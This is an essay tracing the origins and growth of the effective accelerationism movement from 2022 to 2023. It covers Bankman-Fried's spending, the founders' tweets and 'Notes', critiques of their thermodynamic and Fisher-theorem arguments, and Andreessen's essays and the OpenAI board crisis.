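In early 2022 AI safety also gained a prominent supporter in Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was worth an estimated $21 billion. On 28 February the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, its staff said they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. They put the safe development of AI first among their interests, ahead of preventing catastrophic pandemics. They particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

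Bankman-Fried was spending on elections too. According to *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), a profile by FactCheck.org, he provided $23 million of the $28 million the political action committee had raised by the end of June. About half of the committee's election spending supported Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer running in the Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon. Bostrom had thanked Flynn for help with the manuscript of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

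The committee spent $10.5 million supporting Flynn and nearly $940,000 opposing his rival Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) called the $11.4 million total a record for one committee's spending on a candidate in a House primary. The newspaper also found that Protect Our Future had funded another group's $846,000 of spending on Flynn. The total behind him was about $13 million, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). On 17 May he lost to Salinas, who won twice as many votes.

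Flynn called pandemic prevention his first priority, and the committee gave it as its purpose. Reporters were more interested in the donor. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, wrote in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) that "pretty much everyone" was wondering why a cryptocurrency billionaire cared so much about this candidate. Such coverage would have taught voters little about AI, but someone who already knew about effective altruism could have seen a movement trying to buy a seat in Congress. Flynn lost exactly two weeks before the earliest known use of "e/acc". The campaign is therefore a plausible source of irritation with EA, though more with its money and ambition than with its predictions about AI.

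### What technology workers had probably seen

There is only indirect evidence of how many technology workers on Twitter had encountered each of these by the end of May 2022. *Superintelligence* was probably the best known, both to them and to the general public, since it had sold well and Musk had promoted it on Twitter. Many technologists who spent time online knew of Yudkowsky, but few other people did. "Death With Dignity" had drawn a large response on LessWrong, and its slogan was short enough to repeat in a tweet. The GPU example was a few sentences in a very long chat log, so probably only people who followed MIRI closely had read it firsthand.

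The Next Web (2019), a technology news site, covered *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in April 2019, seven months before it appeared in a journal. Some people who wanted faster progress also read it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply on a progress studies forum, called it "influential", though its author wrote the reply for an effective altruism (EA) contest and may have known the paper through EA. Most of the public had probably never heard of the paper.

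The Future Fund announced itself on Twitter, and the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reprinted the tweet. Founders and researchers who wanted grants had a reason to pay attention, but hardly anyone else did. The Flynn campaign got much more general coverage. Axios' *Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary* (2022) brought it national attention in April, but as a story about party leaders and a billionaire's money. Technology workers who followed EA were much more likely than Oregon's voters to connect the campaign with AI risk. E/acc's founders commented on both Bostrom and Bankman-Fried, so at least some of this had reached them.

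## The founding of effective accelerationism, May to July 2022

Four pseudonymous Twitter accounts announced effective accelerationism: Beff Jezos (Verdon), bayeslord, swarthy and jayden. Verdon had met bayeslord and a few others in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, where they talked about the meaning of life and where technology was heading. Bayeslord described those sessions in a March 2023 conversation, available in an unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Five or ten people, perhaps twenty, were there at three or four in the morning. Over "a month or two" the group put into words some beliefs it already held and gave them a joke name.

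### From the first tweets to the *Notes*

On 30 May 2022 bayeslord admitted on Twitter to being "a bit apprehensive about all of this" but thought nobody could prevent it: "You cannot melt the GPUs. Every problem must be solved online." ("Online" is probably engineers' jargon for fixing a system while it is running.) Jayden then announced having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged the other three. Swarthy replied with the name, "e/acc. effective accelerationism". Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* includes a screenshot that dates the reply to 12:12 a.m. on 31 May. Twitter shows times in the reader's time zone, so it may still have been 30 May for some of the founders.

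Swarthy published a newsletter post defining effective accelerationism (e/acc) on 31 May. Verdon also tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism" that month and called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He later admitted to The New Atlantis that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious post. At 3:20 a.m. on 1 June he wrote more angrily that e/acc was what you get when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the "gatekeepers" of AI's power. He added, "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way."

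Swarthy's post has ten numbered points, starting with the claim that humanity's overarching goal is to preserve "the light of consciousness", a phrase from a 2018 tweet by Musk. Swarthy then argues that technology and markets are accelerating and that "this force cannot be stopped". Whoever first controls AI will, in swarthy's view, greatly influence the future of consciousness, so people should act now, while they still can. The last point defines e/acc as ideas and practices meant to "maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity" and let new forms of consciousness flourish. Two passages come from Land's 2017 introduction to accelerationism, so swarthy had read at least some of it.

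In the manifesto's sixth point, swarthy wrote that as technology advances, "it becomes easier to extinguish all conscious life in our corner ...". Bostrom had expressed a similar worry. Swarthy added only that trying to stall progress has risks too. On the movement's first day, e/acc's founders didn't deny that technology might kill everyone, and one of them was nervous about it. They and the people sounding the alarm disagreed about whether anybody could stop, and whether stopping would be safer.

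Swarthy may not have written the post alone. Mother Jones credits Verdon and a group of co-authors with a line about ushering in "the next evolution of consciousness", and CNBC found that line in "the first-ever post about e/acc". Later accounts tend to leave out half the founders. By March 2023 swarthy had stopped tweeting, and one participant in the Spaces conversation called him "lost to the wind". In a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon named only bayeslord as his co-founder.

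There was little activity in June. On the 19th one user posted a design for an e/acc flag, with small stars for technology, the market, alignment and "poasting" (posting too much). It received about 200 likes in ten months. On 10 July Verdon and bayeslord published "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", the fullest early statement of the philosophy.

In December 2023 CNBC reported that the debate "known within tech circles as e/acc vs. decels" had been going round Silicon Valley since 2021, according to a reprint, Newsio's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley’s most dangerous AI debate*. That date is probably a mistake. CNBC gave no evidence for it, and nobody has produced a use of the name from before the end of May 2022. Bayeslord's "month or two" would put the conversations behind the name in that spring. The closest support for CNBC's date is Verdon's memory of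 widespread pessimism in "late 2021, early 2022", but he was describing a mood, not a debate between two named camps. If CNBC meant the general argument over how fast to build AI, then 2021 is far too late, because Yudkowsky was on the accelerating side of it in the 1990s.

### From thermodynamics to markets

The *Notes* are a list of short points that Verdon and bayeslord said they had put together quickly. The two started from "dissipative adaptation", a theory by the physicist Jeremy England. In their version, matter rearranges itself to capture free energy (energy that can do useful work) and use it up, and the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this.

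The argument continues that living things copy themselves because more copies use more free energy, so evolution is a special case of the physical principle. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it lets a creature find resources by recognising patterns. Consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough. Above individual minds are "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation, so it is itself "a form of intelligence". A footnote credits Land with this last idea.

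Verdon and bayeslord then moved from physics to politics. They cited the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They concluded that a civilisation should allow as much variety as possible in its companies, products and rules, and that regulators slow progress by suppressing that variety.

They also gave reasons to distrust central control that don't depend on Fisher. Planners rely on simple models of a chaotic system, they see only part of it, and information decays on its way up a hierarchy. If somebody corrupts the people at the top, everything beneath them suffers. Even the perfect surveillance that a "CCP-style panopticon" (after the Chinese Communist Party) might provide wouldn't help, because planners would still have to reduce what they saw to models that humans can understand.

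The authors concluded that people should follow the "will of the universe" by building larger and smarter civilisations that find and use more energy. Most free energy is far from Earth, and they expected that intelligence would have to move into non-biological forms to reach it. They described e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

### England's result and the "will of the universe"

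England's theory is real physics, but Verdon and bayeslord stretched it a long way. They derived it from a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs together three related but separate results. The relevant one is by the physicist Gavin Crooks, who in 1999 compared the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^ΔS

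Here ΔS is the entropy the process releases into its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with billiards. On a table with no friction, a film of the balls would look as plausible backwards as forwards. On a real table, the balls slow down and warm the cloth. For the reverse to happen, the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat by pushing the balls in just the right directions, which in practice never happens.

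England extended this to compare two different outcomes that a system might reach from the same starting point. Four things affect which is more likely:

- The outcome closer to thermal equilibrium, where nothing more would happen without a push from outside, has an advantage.
- So does the outcome that could more easily revert to the starting point. This tends to count against long, complicated processes.
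- The outcome that on average turns more outside work into heat along the way has an advantage. This is the "dissipative" part.
- So does the outcome for which that amount varies less from one route to another.

Verdon and bayeslord used only the third term, dissipation. England's result is that more dissipation makes an outcome more likely *if the other three terms are equal*, and for living things they are nowhere near equal. A tree is far from equilibrium and took an enormous number of steps to grow, so two of the four terms make it less likely. The critic found no error in England's derivation but objected that nobody can calculate the other terms for anything as complicated as a planet, so we can't use the equation to predict whether life will appear there, let alone whether it will build a galactic civilisation.

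In any case, the result doesn't apply to the universe as a whole. England assumed a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and keeps receiving useful energy from an outside force. A puddle struck by lightning meets those conditions, and so does the Earth, which gets sunlight. The universe has no known outside source of energy, so England's equation doesn't show that it tends toward any particular state.

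The Earth is only a slightly better case for e/acc. Sunlight becomes heat whether it lands on a forest or on bare rock, though more slowly in a forest, so the total dissipation is about the same. Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but much nearer the sun, receives roughly as much sunlight in total and has no life.

Living things would also be a poor way to produce entropy, if that were the goal. The critic compared letting bacteria multiply on a supply of nutrients with dropping the nutrients into a black hole. Dropping them into any realistic black hole left by a dead star produces more entropy, however long the bacteria keep dividing.

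But even if the physics were right and the universe did tend towards bigger civilisations, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to help. Nature also tended to kill a large share of infants, and people were right to resist. One reader made the same point under the *Notes*, imagining a doctor who explains the nitrogen cycle instead of treating your mother's cancer, because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil.

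In December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether people should be wary of reducing civilisation to an equation. Verdon answered that you can choose whether to believe in gravity but not whether to obey it, and that the same is true of thermodynamics. The comparison hurts his case. If growth is as inevitable as gravity, it doesn't need a movement to promote it. If "decels" can prevent it, as Verdon plainly feared, then the laws of physics permit slowing down and he needs some other reason not to.

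He did give one in the same interview, telling Fridman that because "we cherish this beautiful state of matter", meaning life and consciousness, we have to make it grow to preserve it. This is a better argument, but it starts from valuing life and consciousness, not from thermodynamics. Most people who worry about AI share that value, but they think building AI as fast as possible is a likely way to lose what we cherish, and no theorem about dissipation can settle whether they are right.

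### Fisher's theorem

Fisher's theorem also holds under narrower conditions than Verdon and bayeslord gave it. A simple version is easy to derive. Suppose a population contains several types. Type *i* makes up a share p_i of the population and grows at a constant rate w_i, so the average growth rate is w̄ = Σ p_i w_i. A type that grows faster than average gains share, at the rate p_i(w_i − w̄). The average growth rate therefore rises at the rate

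Σ p_i w_i (w_i − w̄) = Var(w),

which is the variance of the growth rates. If half of a country's firms grow by 2% a year and half by 4%, the average is 3%, and it rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster firms take over. If every firm grows by 3%, the average never changes.

Some of the reasoning does carry over from genes to firms, but only as a claim about growth. "Fitness" in the theorem means just how fast something multiplies, so a casino chain can be very fit. To conclude that variety serves civilisation, you also have to assume that the fastest-growing firms do people the most good, which advocates of regulation dispute.

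Fisher's result is also hard to apply to markets because he counted only the differences that parents reliably pass on to their offspring, and only the change due to selection, with the environment held constant. Firms copy their rivals, change their strategies, merge and lobby for new laws. Fisher didn't prove that markets improve through trial and error, though there are good economic arguments that they do.

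The most serious problem with applying the theorem to AI is that selection needs survivors. In the theorem, a bad variant loses share to better ones, as a failed restaurant does. But people who fear extinction expect a badly designed AI to destroy the whole population, including the better variants that were supposed to replace it. Verdon conceded in March 2023 that more variance brings "more potential for downside, sure", but thought the extra upside made up for it. Whether it does depends on how bad the worst case is, which the theorem has no term for.

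His favourite example of variety at work was the pandemic. He said China imposed one policy on everybody, whereas American states tried different ones and learned from the results. But state governments made those policies, so even if he was right, the example supports having many regulators instead of one, which is different from having none.

The remarks about planners are stronger than either borrowed theorem. Many free-market economists had made similar ones, as had More, and the point that officials can be ignorant or corrupt doesn't depend on thermodynamics. But these arguments work best against officials who try to direct a whole economy. An authority can ban a poison without being able to predict the price of bread. The *Notes* don't address whether a rule about large AI models would be more like banning a poison or more like planning an economy.

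### What the founders were arguing against

The founders' early texts are better evidence of their motives than anything they said later, because they wrote them before e/acc had a reputation to protect. The most telling is Bayeslord's line about melting the GPUs, which matches the example from Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo and was written before *AGI Ruin* appeared. Bayeslord had therefore either read the MIRI logs or picked up the phrase from somebody who had, and was arguing with it the day before the earliest known use of the movement's name.

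The 1 June tweet is about power, not predictions of doom. Verdon didn't say who the gatekeepers were. He may have meant effective altruists, governments, or AI companies that kept their best models to themselves. In March 2023 the founders complained about all three.

The *Notes* name their opponents more openly. Verdon and bayeslord wrote that over-regulation slows the advance of civilisation and contrasted their view with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA". Near the end, they listed replies to "AGI alarmists". Sorting the text's points by what they reject would show how much of it is a reply to AI caution.

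Counting each separate item between the introduction and the closing "in a nutshell" line, except the heading above the final list, gives 36 points. Each point goes into one category, according to what it explicitly rejects. A point counts as a reply to AI caution if it names opponents of AGI or belongs to the list addressed to "AGI alarmists".

| What the point rejects | Number of points | Example |
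|---|---|---|
| AI caution | 8 | There is no need to fear intelligent machines that lack consciousness |
| Central control or restraint in general | 9 | Regulators' models are too simple |
| Transhumanism | 1 | E/acc has no special loyalty to biological life |
| Nothing | 18 | Evolution is a special case of a thermodynamic principle |

Some of these points could be classified differently. Three of the eight replies to "alarmists" are complaints about transhumanists who want to keep the human form, and leaving them out reduces the count to five. Two of the general points, one against slowing progress and one against "fear-mongering" about new technology, might be about AI, and adding them to the original eight makes ten. On any reasonable reading, AI caution is a real target but takes up less than a third of the text, and half of the points don't argue against anyone.

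A count like this can't show why the authors wrote. Someone annoyed by a single essay might easily write eighteen points of physics to answer it. The categories also overlap, which the table doesn't show. "Panopticon" was Bostrom's word too, and bayeslord later cited *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as a motive, so some of the points about central control in general may have been answers to Bostrom.

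The replies to the alarmists are mostly about what deserves to exist. According to these replies, more intelligent beings will win out because they are better at finding resources, and attachment to the human form will one day seem as mistaken as the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. Another argument is that if every species among our ancestors had feared its successors, we would not be here. These claims may be true, but they would not reassure anyone worried about human survival, because most of those ancestral species no longer exist.

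In late 2023 Yudkowsky said that he and Verdon seemed to disagree only about whether the outcomes were good, not about which actions would lead to them, according to *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, a LessWrong post by Zvi Mowshowitz. A commenter on the post shared a friend's more charitable reading, that e/acc is an "alignment by default" philosophy. On this reading, Verdon trusted markets to weed out murderous AI because killing everybody would be bad for business and would leave less consciousness in the world. Verdon's interview with Fridman supports this reading. He compared the market's effect on AI to the domestication of wolves, and said that customers wouldn't buy unreliable systems if they were liable for the damage.

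The *Notes* contain one reply that experiments might conceivably test. Some people fear that AI will replace us with "zombies", machines that are intelligent but feel nothing. Verdon and bayeslord answered that conscious minds would outcompete zombies, but they gave no evidence. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post wrote "citation needed on both sides of that debate", which seems right.

### The founders' own account

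The conversation of 3 March 2023 is the earliest detailed account of the founders' motives. It took place in front of a friendly audience that included Andreessen, more than three weeks before the pause letter became public, so anger at the letter cannot have shaped the founders' account of 2022. But ChatGPT had come out and Bankman-Fried's exchange had collapsed, and both events could have affected their memories. The transcript is also rough, with gaps and question marks against some speakers, so its exact wording is less reliable than its general sense.

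Verdon first explained the founding as mockery. He said the group had "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on a wider group he called hall monitors, after the pupils who police school corridors. "We bonded over that," he added. Effective altruism was popular, so they decided to "troll them a bit", and someone called Zesty came up with the name. This was presumably swarthy, whose Twitter handle was @zestular. The name itself and the tweets of that week support Verdon's account.

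Bayeslord remembered a more serious worry: "I just don't want to live in a panopticon." He had read Bostrom's vulnerable-world paper when it came out in 2019 and took it as recommending a "global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government", though Bostrom had been more guarded. The pandemic made such a system seem more realistic. Then people like Bankman-Fried began "building up some power" in politics, and bayeslord started to think that this kind of government might arrive quickly.

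In March 2023, he dated a conversation with Verdon about this to "last January", which could mean January 2023 or January 2022. If it took place in 2023, it is useless as evidence about origins. January 2022 fits better, because Bankman-Fried was ruined by January 2023, and later in the March discussion bayeslord said this had dashed effective altruists' political hopes. But in January 2022 the Future Fund hadn't launched and the primary Flynn lost was four months away, so bayeslord may have been combining events from several months. No known writing by the founders from May to July 2022 mentions Bankman-Fried, so that part of the story relies only on memory.

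Verdon also said he had talented friends who were depressed about the future because they had read too much LessWrong or Yudkowsky, and that he had heard of some who had taken their own lives. He wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity". If this is accurate, the earlier alarm provoked e/acc directly, through its effect on readers rather than its proposals. The timing is plausible, since "Death With Dignity" had appeared only two months before the name. But Verdon didn't mention that essay, and unhappy friends don't appear in the 2022 texts. He had also been gloomy himself, which he traced to physics and the eventual heat death of the universe.

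His last explanation had little to do with AI safety. He said e/acc was "cooked up" when talented engineers at big technology companies felt "crushed by top-down bureaucracy" and wanted to break free. This matches his tweet of 1 June 2022 about engineers who had had enough, as well as his own life. He had worked at X, Alphabet's secretive research laboratory, and told Fridman that he started an anonymous account because guarding his speech had been restricting his thoughts more than he had realised. He founded his company around the time he co-wrote the manifesto. He left his job, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on GPUs.

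When he spoke to Fridman, nine months after the Spaces conversation, his emphasis had shifted. He began with a general pessimism about technology, which he thought social media algorithms had amplified, and with pressure to conform in everything from company management to AI research. Effective altruism came up later in the interview. This account makes the movement sound less like a quarrel with one community, and by then he had reasons to prefer it, since Forbes had just revealed his name and he had investors to think about. The March account is probably more reliable, because it is closer to the events and less flattering.

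Bayeslord thought the group had invented very little. He said the beliefs were "already there in a lot of people" and the label let those people find one another. He may well have been right about the enthusiasm for markets and growth, which is much older than e/acc. But many people had held those beliefs for years without founding a movement. The founders of e/acc came together by making fun of effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and one of them was arguing with Yudkowsky's example the day before the name appeared. Without the earlier alarm about AI, disgruntled engineers might still have formed an optimistic movement in 2022, but it would have needed a different name and something else to unite its members.

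## How the movement grew before and after the pause letter

At the end of 2022, effective accelerationism had a name and a set of principles but very few readers. A year later, some of Silicon Valley's best-known investors had put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, and hundreds of people had danced under its slogans in a San Francisco nightclub. If the pause letter caused this growth, most of it should have come after the letter was published on 29 March 2023.

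Nobody seems to have published monthly counts of the movement's followers, profiles with its label, or searches for its name. The surviving evidence is some tweets with their like counts, one figure for Verdon's followers, press reports about the label, and the reasons a few supporters gave. It shows that e/acc was growing before the letter, but not how much faster it grew afterwards.

### Like counts from June 2022 to March 2023

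Know Your Meme recorded how many likes several tweets about e/acc had received. The flag design, posted in June 2022, had 211. On 16 October, a user got 176 for joking that a shortage of the stimulant Adderall and San Francisco's decriminalisation of magic mushrooms were "a critical hit against e/acc". The most popular of the tweets, with 214 likes, came the next day and made fun of the movement, describing a supporter at a party who had explained that the point was to let robots murder us and explore the galaxy without us. The audience had hardly changed in four months.

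Tweets drew much more engagement early in 2023. On 30 January a meme mocking people who want to cut energy use got 1,109 likes and 417,400 views. On 8 March Grimes, a musician with many contacts in the technology industry, got 4,206 likes and 763,300 views for a tweet that apparently asked accelerationists to do a thousand times more alignment research. Two days later a tweet got 1,190 likes for teasing a young software engineer who fears AI after reading LessWrong and will expect utopia next week after reading e/acc. All three tweets came before the pause letter, and even the least popular had five times as many likes as any of the 2022 examples.

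These are not a random sample. Know Your Meme presumably picked tweets that had done well, and much of Grimes's total came from her own fans. But the rise fits bayeslord's 3 March remark that "the label went viral" and that the founders were surprised. In the diyhpl.us transcript of that conversation, another participant still called e/acc "kind of a nerdy thing".

The movement's audience had therefore begun to grow before anyone outside a small circle had seen the pause letter. This is evidence against the letter having started the growth, but not against AI alarm in general having done so, because alarm was spreading at the same time. Roose first heard of e/acc around December 2022, when its members already complained about an "emerging narrative" that AI threatened humanity. On 26 January the New York Post ran a story about scientists who warned that rogue AI could kill everyone. On 20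 February Yudkowsky told the hosts of Bankless, a popular cryptocurrency podcast, that he expected AI to do so. Many of Bankless's listeners were technologists who had never visited LessWrong.

### Andreessen joins the conversation

In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers. On 3 March somebody leaked its weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, through a file-sharing network. The founders spoke with Andreessen the same day. A participant named Amjad, evidently Amjad Masad of the programming company Replit, called the leak "amazing" and wanted more leaks like it.

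Bayeslord defended leaks on grounds of safety, arguing that if only a few companies have powerful models, a criminal who builds one gains a huge advantage over everybody else. Letting models spread as they improve would allow everyone's defences to improve too. The argument gave e/acc a practical cause that a programmer could support without any interest in thermodynamics, and accelerationists later used it in fights over regulating open-weight models.

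Andreessen was by far the most influential person in the conversation. He had co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wasn't sure he counted as a "full effective accelerationist", so he described his own view and asked whether it matched. Verdon confirmed that it did, replying "Nailed it."

Marc Andreessen's main argument was about stagnation. He said that since the 1970s society had suffered from too little change rather than too much. In his view, people were worse off than they would have been with faster growth, and politics had become a fight over shares of a fixed total. He had made much the same complaint in his 2020 essay "It's Time to Build", and it was not a response to warnings about AI.

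He also objected to the precautionary principle, which he thought gave the moral credit to people who prevent things. He was particularly worried about the European Union, whose officials, in his account, accepted that they had lost the race to create new technology and now hoped to lead the world in regulating it. Since global companies often find it easiest to follow the strictest rules everywhere, bad European laws could affect Americans too.

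Andreessen's fear of central control was the reason most closely connected with AI safety. He imagined a "priestly class of intellectuals" in San Francisco or Oxford who would work out the best path for civilisation and use the state to impose it. He called this "the communist impulse". He thought concern about existential risk was already "saturating" the large AI companies, which were restricting what users could get their models to say.

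Andreessen compared safety advocates to Lenin, who spent decades writing articles that hardly anyone read, until the German government gave him money and put him on a train to Russia. The moral was "beware of scribblers". Amjad asked how people could have prevented a future in which Yudkowsky was president of the EU. Andreessen suggested acting before the regulations arrived, or settling in "for a long war".

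Andreessen already disliked the earlier alarm about AI, and its influence inside AI companies, 26 days before the pause letter appeared, so the letter cannot have prompted his opposition. He was also worried that such alarm could lead to violence. He said he had been an obvious target when Ted Kaczynski was mailing bombs to people connected with technology, and that he had not opened physical mail since. He warned that somebody who truly believed the world was ending "would do anything". When Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to bomb data centres, he confirmed a suspicion that Andreessen already had.

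The founders had also prepared their case against regulation. Bayeslord mentioned proposals to license the training of AI models and to control GPUs, and he thought governments could most easily slow AI through the supply of chips. But he also thought effective altruists were struggling to convince American regulators that AI mattered at all. On 11 March he and Verdon debated AI safety with the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz for more than two hours on the podcast Moment of Zen. The episode, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, included discussion of the hidden costs of emphasising downsides and why safety is "the wrong frame". The pause letter gave e/acc's leaders few new arguments, but they now had a reason to think regulation was closer.

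### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen published his first long reply to the alarm on 6 June, a week after the extinction statement. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) promised an infinitely patient tutor for every child, faster science and rapidly growing wages. He then addressed five fears: that AI would kill us all, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejected the first four and accepted the last.

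Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error. In his view, animals fight because they evolved through a struggle for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive "than your toaster will". But Bostrom's argument applies to any capable machine with a goal, even if it is neither alive nor aggressive, so Andreessen would have to show that capable machines won't have goals.

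Andreessen came closer to doing so later that month, when Ben Thompson questioned him for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. He thought the paperclip machine story contradicted itself, because the machine has to be clever enough to escape every control yet stupid enough to think that only paperclips matter. He added that chatbots could already reason well about morality.

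Thompson pointed out that Andreessen was making a similar separation himself, since he expected AI to become more intelligent than people without acquiring any drives. The point about chatbots also has a gap, because a system that can explain why murder is wrong has shown that it understands the argument, but not that the argument controls what it does. This part of the dispute depends on how intelligence and goals are connected, which neither man settled.

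The essay focuses more on the motives of the people giving the warnings. Andreessen borrowed the theory of "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from the economics of regulation. During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. In his version, safety advocates were the Baptists and the bootleggers were AI executives who wanted rules that would keep out new competitors, and he warned that the bootleggers usually win.

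That worry had some basis. Shin (2023) noted in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Altman had urged a Senate subcommittee in May to regulate AI. But Andreessen also called AI risk a cult and accused professional safety researchers of being "paid to be doomers". He presented airstrikes on data centres as part of the doomers' position. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that Yudkowsky was hardly a typical critic of AI.

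The essay links to coverage of the pause letter, to Yudkowsky's article in TIME and to a report that Hinton had left Google to speak about the dangers. Explaining his timing to Thompson, Andreessen said people could hold whatever opinions they liked, but the "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals. He said the demands for regulation had got to the point where "I couldn't just let that continue".

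The best evidence that the 2023 alarm strengthened the opposition is an influential man's statement that it led him to write a widely read attack on AI safety. He said he was responding more to proposed laws than to predictions of doom. His statement is evidence that the alarm prompted him to act, but not that it shaped his beliefs, which he had already described in March.

He had other motives. He told Stratechery that the technology industry had a duty to explain itself, because over the previous decade its critics had gone from calling its work trivial to calling it "pure evil". He also said that official mistakes during the pandemic had shaken his trust in experts. He had money at stake too, because his firm invests in AI. Disconnect, a blog critical of the industry, suggested that AI was a new story to replace cryptocurrency, which his firm had promoted heavily before it collapsed. That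 could explain why he wanted people excited about AI, but his enthusiasm for technology and dislike of regulation long predated the collapse.

### Investors' profiles and the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*

On 28 July 2023, Business Insider reported on technology leaders putting "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. In early September, the Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) named Andreessen and Tan and called e/acc the latest obscure philosophy. The New Atlantis also named Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the note-taking company Notion; Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of the customer-service company Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official.

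Ordinary users also adopted the "e/acc" label. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quoted Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer who had noticed it on more and more profiles in the months before December 2023. By then, supporters had invented at least seven variants. The design theorist Ruby Justice Thelot said on a podcast that labels like this appeal to people who want to feel that they are doing good work and have a common enemy. People could therefore add "e/acc" to their profiles much as students add their college, so a count of profiles, if one existed, would overstate the number of committed believers.

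Andreessen's next essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which he posted on 16 October, was much broader than his first. In it he praised markets, energy, population growth and ambition, and endorsed accelerationism by name. He had evidently listened to the founders, since his call for "embracing variance" repeats a phrase that Verdon used in the March conversation, and he named Verdon's and bayeslord's Twitter accounts among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Their accounts come first in the list, probably because it is roughly alphabetical with Twitter handles at the top.

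Andreessen also changed the philosophy. Verdon was willing to see machines succeed humanity, whereas Andreessen insisted that people would always be the masters of technology and that "all the machines work for us". A supporter who learned about accelerationism from Andreessen would have found a more conventional hope for human prosperity.

A section called "The Enemy" gives some idea of what Andreessen was reacting to. It begins with twelve slogans that he blamed for demoralising society, such as "sustainability" and "tech ethics". Twelve statements follow that each name one or more enemies. Sorting these 24 entries by their main target gives the following result:

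| Target | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 1 | "Existential risk" |
| Caution about technology in general | 6 | The precautionary principle, "tech ethics" |
| Environmental and social obligations | 7 | "Sustainability", "stakeholder capitalism" |
| Governments, experts and failing institutions | 7 | Central planning, the "ivory tower" |
| Stagnation and lack of ambition | 3 | Nietzsche's Last Man, who wants only comfort |

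Which entries count as being about AI is debatable. "Existential risk" also covers nuclear war and pandemics, so strictly speaking no entry is about AI alone. But Andreessen may have had AI in mind when he attacked caution in general, and in June he had described AI alignment as a form of speech control, which is also on his list of enemies. Counting all of those entries would bring the total to eight, a third of the list.

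Even on that generous count, most of the list has nothing to do with AI safety. Andreessen said the demoralisation campaign had lasted six decades, and he used nuclear power as his example of the harm done by the precautionary principle. Elsewhere in the manifesto he called preventing AI that could save lives "a form of murder", but he treated AI caution as one case of an older hostility to technology.

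The manifesto brought the movement more attention. Mother Jones called it the culmination of e/acc's rise and noted that the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein rebutted it in his first column after three months of leave.

### The nightclub, the OpenAI board and Forbes

On 6 November, a few hours after OpenAI's developer event, hundreds of people attended a party called "Keep AI Open". Verdon's company was one of the sponsors, and the banners read "Accelerate or Die" and "Come and Take It". Roose called it a coming-out party for the movement. Until then e/acc had few institutions. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and had hoped to find allies, told Dodds that e/acc didn't seem to have "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that".

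On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Some board members had ties to effective altruism, and many accelerationists immediately concluded that doomers had tried to stop AI. Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, called the firing "the doomer terrorist opening salvo" eight hours after it was announced. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next day, as Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Verdon advised his followers to make sure their companies' boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Altman was back in charge less than a week after the firing.

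The accelerationists had probably misread the dispute. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part. The directors mainly feared that Altman was concentrating power and escaping their supervision. But investors who believed that safety advocates had nearly destroyed a company worth tens of billions of dollars had a stronger reason to oppose them than any open letter could provide.

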